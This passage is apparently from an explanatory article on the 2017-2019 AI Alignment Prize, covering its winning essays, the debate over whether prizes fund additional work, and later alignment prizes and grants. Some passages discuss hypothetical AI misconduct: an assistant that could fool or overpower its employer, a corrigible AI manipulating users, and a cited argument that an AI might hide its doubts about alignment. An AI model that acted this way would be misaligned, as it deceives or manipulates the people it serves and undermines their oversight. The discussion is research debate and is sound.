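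Armstrong built his later work around the same conclusion, including a June 2019 research agenda that links back to the winning post. According to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences, but people would have to build in the right assumptions and definitions. The raw material is now a set of simple comparisons rather than a list of weighted values. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes each comparison, "A is better than B", as tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI sorts the comparisons by level, starts with the person's most general views about their own values, and works down to a single function that scores whole histories of the world.

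By 2022 Armstrong was working on what happens when the concepts behind a goal stop making sense. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he compared this to physicists giving up the ether, the substance they had thought light travelled through. They had to extend the old results to a new framework rather than throw out all the physics that had relied on the ether. An AI would have to do the same with its goals. Everitt and Hutter's reader had raised a similar question about unfamiliar situations.

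One critic of the 2019 agenda feared it would lock in people's values before anyone knew how to do philosophy reliably. The critic would have worried less about applying it to a philosopher such as William MacAskill. Zhu had raised a similar concern in round two.

### Zhu's well-meaning assistant

Zhu's winning posts include *Reframing misaligned AGI's* (2018), one of four he published together. Zhu thought people tend to picture a misaligned AI as an enemy, which doesn't suit an AI trained to win human approval. He suggested imagining a personal assistant who is really trying to help, but who grew up in a completely different culture, has no innate sense of pain, empathy or love, and learned everything about human values from Wikipedia. The assistant also has enormous resources, could easily fool or overpower its employer, and might take a catastrophic action for reasons that seem obviously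 correct to it. Zhu thought a sensible person would flee from such an assistant.

A reader objected that this assistant's problem is ignorance, so making it smarter would solve it, and that the dangerous AI is one that understands our values perfectly but has other goals. Zhu replied that he meant only a particular class of AI, and agreed that one with the right goal would act well once it was smart enough. He worried about the period before that, when it might try to serve our values and fail. In Garrabrant's terms, the design isn't robust to scaling down. The reader accepted this.

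The moderator who featured the post on LessWrong praised it as short, concrete and easy to understand, unlike most writing on the subject, but worried that such simple pictures could mislead people. The worry was fair, because the post contains no evidence that approval-trained systems would turn out like the assistant. Christiano, who funded the prize, soon wrote his own post, and Zhu acknowledged that Christiano's idea of a misaligned AI was different.

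### Corrigibility and the messiah

Zhu's essay, posted late on the night the second round closed, argued that corrigibility is nowhere near enough for alignment. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its operators correct it and to help them do so. In Christiano's description, a corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control.

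He compared a corrigible AI to a messiah who sincerely wants to help his followers, listens to their criticism and is open about his plans. The messiah never has to force anyone to do anything, and if he decides that his followers should all drink cyanide, they may happily do it.

In Zhu's main story, a corrigible AI saves the world from self-destruction and cures every disease. People upload their minds to a virtual world and ask for better and better experiences, approving every step the AI takes, until nearly all of them have chosen to spend eternity in bliss. The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks the AI to help animals suffering in the wild. It replies that this would take computing power away from the blissful humans. They would probably have cared about the animals if they had thought about it first, but they never did, and now they don't want anyone to disturb them.

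The most detailed reply came from a reader who agreed that corrigibility isn't sufficient but thought it would help a great deal. If a corrigible messiah poisoned a few followers, the others could tell him to stop, and he would. The reader also noticed that Zhu had left the words "help me" out of Christiano's description. This made the AI seem to take over correcting its builders' mistakes, when Christiano meant that it should help people stay in control. The reader suggested limiting the danger through methods such as quantilization or keeping the AI to a narrow field.

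Zhu restored the missing words, though he said they didn't change his view. He made larger changes elsewhere in the essay, writing that a corrigible superintelligence would probably improve people's lives greatly and avoid killing everyone, but might still waste most of the good the future could hold. He also became more hopeful about limiting an AI's abilities, which he called his biggest update from the reader's comment.

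Zhu had also claimed that such an AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. Another commenter explained that the AI picks the action a person would approve of if shown it now, and doesn't try to win more approval later. Zhu withdrew the claim about yes-men, but still expected the AI to influence people in some undesirable direction, because many futures are compatible with approval at every step.

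The discussion left open when an AI's help becomes manipulation. One commenter imagined a user asking an AI for help staying alive. The AI converts the user to a religion, because church members have people to support them. The AI's overseer might see this as education, and the user might later see it as manipulation. Commenters disagreed about whether this would be a failure of corrigibility or some other kind of failure.

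Another objection was that the story has little to do with AI, since a civilization could make the same mistake with any technology that gives people what they want in the short term. Zhu largely agreed, but thought AI made the problem worse by giving one group far more power than everyone else. If that group never listened to reasonable people, the world might never recover. Zhu and his most detailed critic eventually agreed on the narrower claim that people controlling a very powerful tool could get permanently stuck in a bad situation because they reasoned badly about what matters.

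Zhu called the missing skill metaphilosophical competence, and he stated his thesis in the title of another post, *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment*. A reader found the term confusing, because metaphilosophy normally means the study of what philosophy is and how people do it, while Zhu seemed to mean a mixture of rationality and being good at philosophy. Zhu admitted that it probably was confusing, and said he suspected that anyone good enough at one of these would be good enough at all of them. The reader wasn't convinced, and pointed out that a machine could work out what it is rational to do without having any motive to do it.

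Corrigibility has remained a subject for prizes and grants. In the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave Ryan Carey $2,500 for a post about it, and *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, which launched a later $100,000 contest, lists it among the most important problems in alignment. Funders have also considered worries similar to Zhu's about the people in control. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* warns that corrigible AI could strengthen dictatorships, and treats research on that risk as particularly valuable. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) argues that training an AI to be certain that it should align with humans may teach it to suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on this, or to hide its doubts.

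## Did the prize bring out work that would not have been done otherwise?

Everitt and Hutter won $5,000, the largest award of the second round, for a 67-page paper. In a comment on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement, a reader questioned the point of the award, since the paper was already in the works and just happened to come out during the contest. The reader took the prize's aim to be research that nobody would have done, or not so soon, without it, and by that standard the award had apparently achieved nothing.

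### Should a prize pay only for additional work?

The fullest reply came from someone who spoke of the prize money as their own. This person wanted people who do good alignment work to reliably have plenty of money. Refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway saves money only because the funder keeps it instead of giving it to a researcher. It also gives every winner a reason to look as if they had needed the prize, so nobody can tell who really did. The writer already wished there were less social pressure of this kind.

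Another commenter thought a prize should reward good output, whether or not it would have existed anyway, and compared this to training forecasters. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Someone who aims only at calibration can achieve it by predicting the long-run average every day, which is useless, so it is better to train for overall accuracy and treat poor calibration as one thing to improve.

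A third argument was that if the organizers wanted to make alignment research more respected, it didn't matter whether the prize had motivated the winners, as long as people trusted the judges to pick the most useful work. Everitt wrote in his thank-you note that the recognition was more important than the money, which fits this argument.

The critic agreed that it is hard to select for additional work without odd side effects, but thought this paper was far from borderline. When one of the organizers asked how a rule might draw the line, the critic didn't want a written rule at all, because entrants would learn to satisfy it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

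These are good reasons not to make need a condition of entry, but they don't settle whether the prize was a good use of the money. Christiano had an obvious alternative, because in *Funding for alignment research* (2017) he had offered to pay independent researchers $10,000 a month in advance. At that rate, the $60,000 he spent on the prize would have paid one researcher for six months.

He had also thought about how a funder and a researcher should divide the credit. After a grant, the researcher could ask him to value the finished work and then sell him up to half the credit for it. In his example, Alice gets a $60,000 grant for six months of work, which he values at $300,000. She sells him 30% of the credit for $90,000, which pays for her next six months, and from then on counts only 70% of the impact as hers, so they can't both claim the whole result. The Alignment Prize had no such arrangement,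 and most of the evidence about its effects comes from what people volunteered in comments.

### What winners and entrants said

A reader of the January results asked whether the winners would have written their entries anyway. Garrabrant replied that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had been in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it. He thought that finishing it had also started him writing in public and led to his later posts. If he was right, the first round helped bring about the posts that won him second prize in April. Another researcher worked with him to turn the taxonomy into a formal paper and entered it in round two. That researcher also tried to finish a sequel before the deadline but didn't manage it.

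Kosoy said something similar about *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, the essay that won the third round. Kosoy is usually reluctant to publish without substantial theorems, but thought an essay would suit this prize. Without the prize, the essay would probably not exist, or would have come out much later. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the essay $7,500 and praised it for explaining why Kosoy was working on these problems, concretely enough for others to disagree. Others took up the agenda, and ALTER, a research organization, later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to it submitted before October 2023.

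In both cases, the prize seems to have changed what the researcher wrote up more than what they studied. That is still useful, because other people can't use an idea that is never shared. But both researchers were guessing about what they would have done without the prize, and both had won money from its organizers.

There is less evidence for the April entries themselves. Kosoy's post on quantilization is full of theorems, and by Kosoy's own account that kind of work would probably have appeared anyway. Armstrong's paper with Mindermann came out before the round opened, so the round can't have prompted it. Zhu posted his corrigibility essay on the closing night, which suggests the deadline at least affected when he finished it.

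The contest also prompted work from some people who didn't win. One reader of the January results reported putting real effort into alignment for the first time. The reader was confident that the money wasn't the reason, and guessed that the prize helped by showing that serious researchers wanted ideas from "random amateur LW readers like me". Another reader planned to rush out some work on reference, the question of how words and thoughts pick out things in the world, and joked that the prize was working as intended. That reader found the philosophical literature no help and had nothing ready to submit.

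The contest discouraged others. When it closed, one commenter, who had felt this way in round two, suggested that about 30 people had entered early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. The figure of 30 is the first round's entry count minus the last round's, so it is weak evidence of how many people felt discouraged. A second commenter had stopped paying attention because most of the winners seemed to be established people who would have done the work anyway. A third had considered writing more to compete for the money, but didn't.

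Alexander Turner is the best example of a newcomer who did well. He won $2,500 in the third round for two posts on whitelisting, which lets an AI cause only approved kinds of side effects. He worked on whitelisting in his spare time, for perhaps five to ten hours a week, while doing coursework and research on molecule design. The second post deals with "clinginess", the tendency of such an AI to stop other people from changing things too. He spent about 13 hours on that post, after a comment convinced him that clinginess was the method's worst flaw.

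Turner shared the top places in the fourth round, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where he had been an intern, announced his win (CHAI, 2019). But he had developed whitelisting for his application to CHAI and then extended it as a project for a statistics course. He didn't say that the prize had led him to do this work.

### Where the money went

| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
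|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 3 to December 31, 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January 15 to March 31, 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April 15 to June 30, 2018 | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July 15 to December 31, 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

In the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded two first prizes of $7,500 each. Turner won one for a method that penalizes an AI for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Garrabrant and Abram Demski won the other for *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai received $2,500 each. Christiano's list of grant recipients already included Carey, who received $10,000 in an early round of grants.

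Kosoy won in the first three rounds, Garrabrant in every round but the third, and Turner in the last two. Awards to these three, including the one Garrabrant shared with Demski, came to $38,000, nearly two-thirds of all the money. Unaffiliated winners' share fell from 27% in the first round to 7% in the second, and the organizers did not list affiliations after that.

A winner's affiliation is a poor guide to whether the work would have happened without the prize, though critics took this pattern of affiliations as a sign that it would have. The two winners who most clearly credited the prize, Garrabrant and Kosoy, both had positions at MIRI, while Turner, a student, gave other reasons for his work.

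### Why the prize ended

Participation clearly fell, but the organizers counted entries in the first two rounds and participants in the third. One person could submit several pieces of work, so the drop from 37 entries to 12 participants may overstate the decline. However, the fourth round was open for more than twice as long as the second, and entries fell from about 15 a month in round two to fewer than two a month in round four.

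The organizers gave the fourth round more time and limited each participant to one entry, which could have several parts. Earlier entrants had sent in lists of work on different topics. Participation did not recover, and on January 20, 2019, the organizers announced that the contest had stimulated a lot of good work but wasn't worth continuing in its current form.

Slepnev, who had suggested closing the contest, explained why in the comments. He thought the first rounds had benefited from novelty, which then wore off. He also thought the prize offered too little money and prestige, but he didn't think more money would fix it. He said people rarely work for a chance of payment unless the sum is "stupidly large", and he expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. More prestige would help, he thought, but it is hard to offer "unless you have a stash of it somewhere".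 He said it wasn't fun to work on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making it grow.

One commenter thought Slepnev was giving up too early. The commenter argued that fewer entries give each person a better chance of winning, so the number of entries should settle at some level above zero. If a round produced nothing good, the organizers could stop then and lose very little. Slepnev replied that a contest with fewer entries is less prestigious and therefore attracts even fewer.

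The numbers don't show which of them is right. In round four the organizers paid out an average of $2,000 per entry, compared with about $400 in round two, and four of the ten entries won. Entrants couldn't have known that the payout and the odds would be so good, because the organizers had promised only $10,000 and nobody knew how few people would enter.

Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons he had learned, and asked people to pester him if he hadn't done it within a month. Several did. One eventually looked through his posts since January, couldn't find the write-up, and asked whether he had ever published it, but nobody answered. The last of the six posts listed on LessWrong's contest page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, is the closing announcement, so he apparently never published it.

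### What readers suggested instead

The simplest suggestion was to accept nominations, so that authors wouldn't have to submit their own work. Another was to drop fixed rounds and pay whenever someone made an advance above a certain standard. If such prizes were large and regular enough, a productive researcher could make a living from them.

A proposal from the same discussion would address the objection to the 67-page paper by splitting the contest into two prizes, one to raise the field's prestige and one for people without funding. For the second prize, the judges would subtract any salary or grants the author had already received for the work. If they valued a paper at $5,000 and the author had earned $4,000 while writing it, they would pay $1,000. Everitt and Hutter would probably have received nothing under this rule. Garrabrant might also have received nothing, although he said the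 prize was the reason he finished his post.

Another commenter defended paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway, provided the payments continue for long enough. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, the aim should be to persuade more people of that calibre to put in the effort, and they will do so only once they see regular payments, which could take more than a year. Expecting important new work within about six months assumes that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can do it. The commenter therefore wanted funders to commit in advance to years of prizes, so that someone could spend six months on an idea and trust that a reward would still be there. This is a strong argument against judging the prize by its first two rounds, though acting on it would have required the organizers to keep running the prize while entries were falling.

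Several people wanted to help beginners instead. One idea was a flat award of a few thousand dollars that each person could win only once. Past winners could then mentor newcomers and collect a smaller sum if those newcomers won. A reader replied that experienced researchers' time was the scarcest resource in the field and that money wouldn't create more of it. The reader thought these researchers should mentor groups, and that people from other fields should teach general research skills.

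### Later prizes and grants

Christiano tried again in early 2022 with a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded. Entrants proposed ways to solve a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is roughly how to train an AI to answer straightforward questions honestly. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy and described working on the problem as a good way to understand its research. ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

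That is more than four times what the Alignment Prize paid over all its rounds, and ARC thought 56 of the proposals deserved money. This counts against Slepnev's fear that a larger prize would mostly attract bad entries. But ARC had also given people a specific problem with worked examples, so the money may not be why the good proposals came in.

A large turnout doesn't prove that a prize led to additional work either. A quick 2022 study by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, quoted a colleague's view that a contest mostly moves existing researchers from one problem to another unless many entrants come from outside the field. The study also found only a weak link between the size of a cash prize and its prestige, which supports Slepnev's view that prestige is hard to buy.

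According to a more recent forum post, *AI safety prizes*, prizes work best when the winner is hard to predict and a solution is easy to check. If the winner is predictable, a funder might as well pay that person in advance. The Alignment Prize did poorly on ease of checking, since the judges relied on their own opinion of each entry. Some of its winners were easier to predict than others. A funder in 2017 could easily have picked out Garrabrant and Kosoy, who were already at MIRI, but would have had little reason to notice Turner.

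Advance funding has since grown substantially. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) announced the first grants from a £27 million programme that the UK AI Security Institute runs with governments, companies and charities. More than 800 applicants proposed work, and the institute shortlisted 101 projects and chose 60 after expert review. Paying in advance lets people start work they couldn't otherwise afford, including work that needs a lot of computing power, but the funder bears the loss if a project fails. Advance funding doesn't guarantee additional work either, because some applicants would have found the money elsewhere. The 41 shortlisted projects that weren't funded could help to measure this. If most of them go ahead anyway, the grants will have made less difference.
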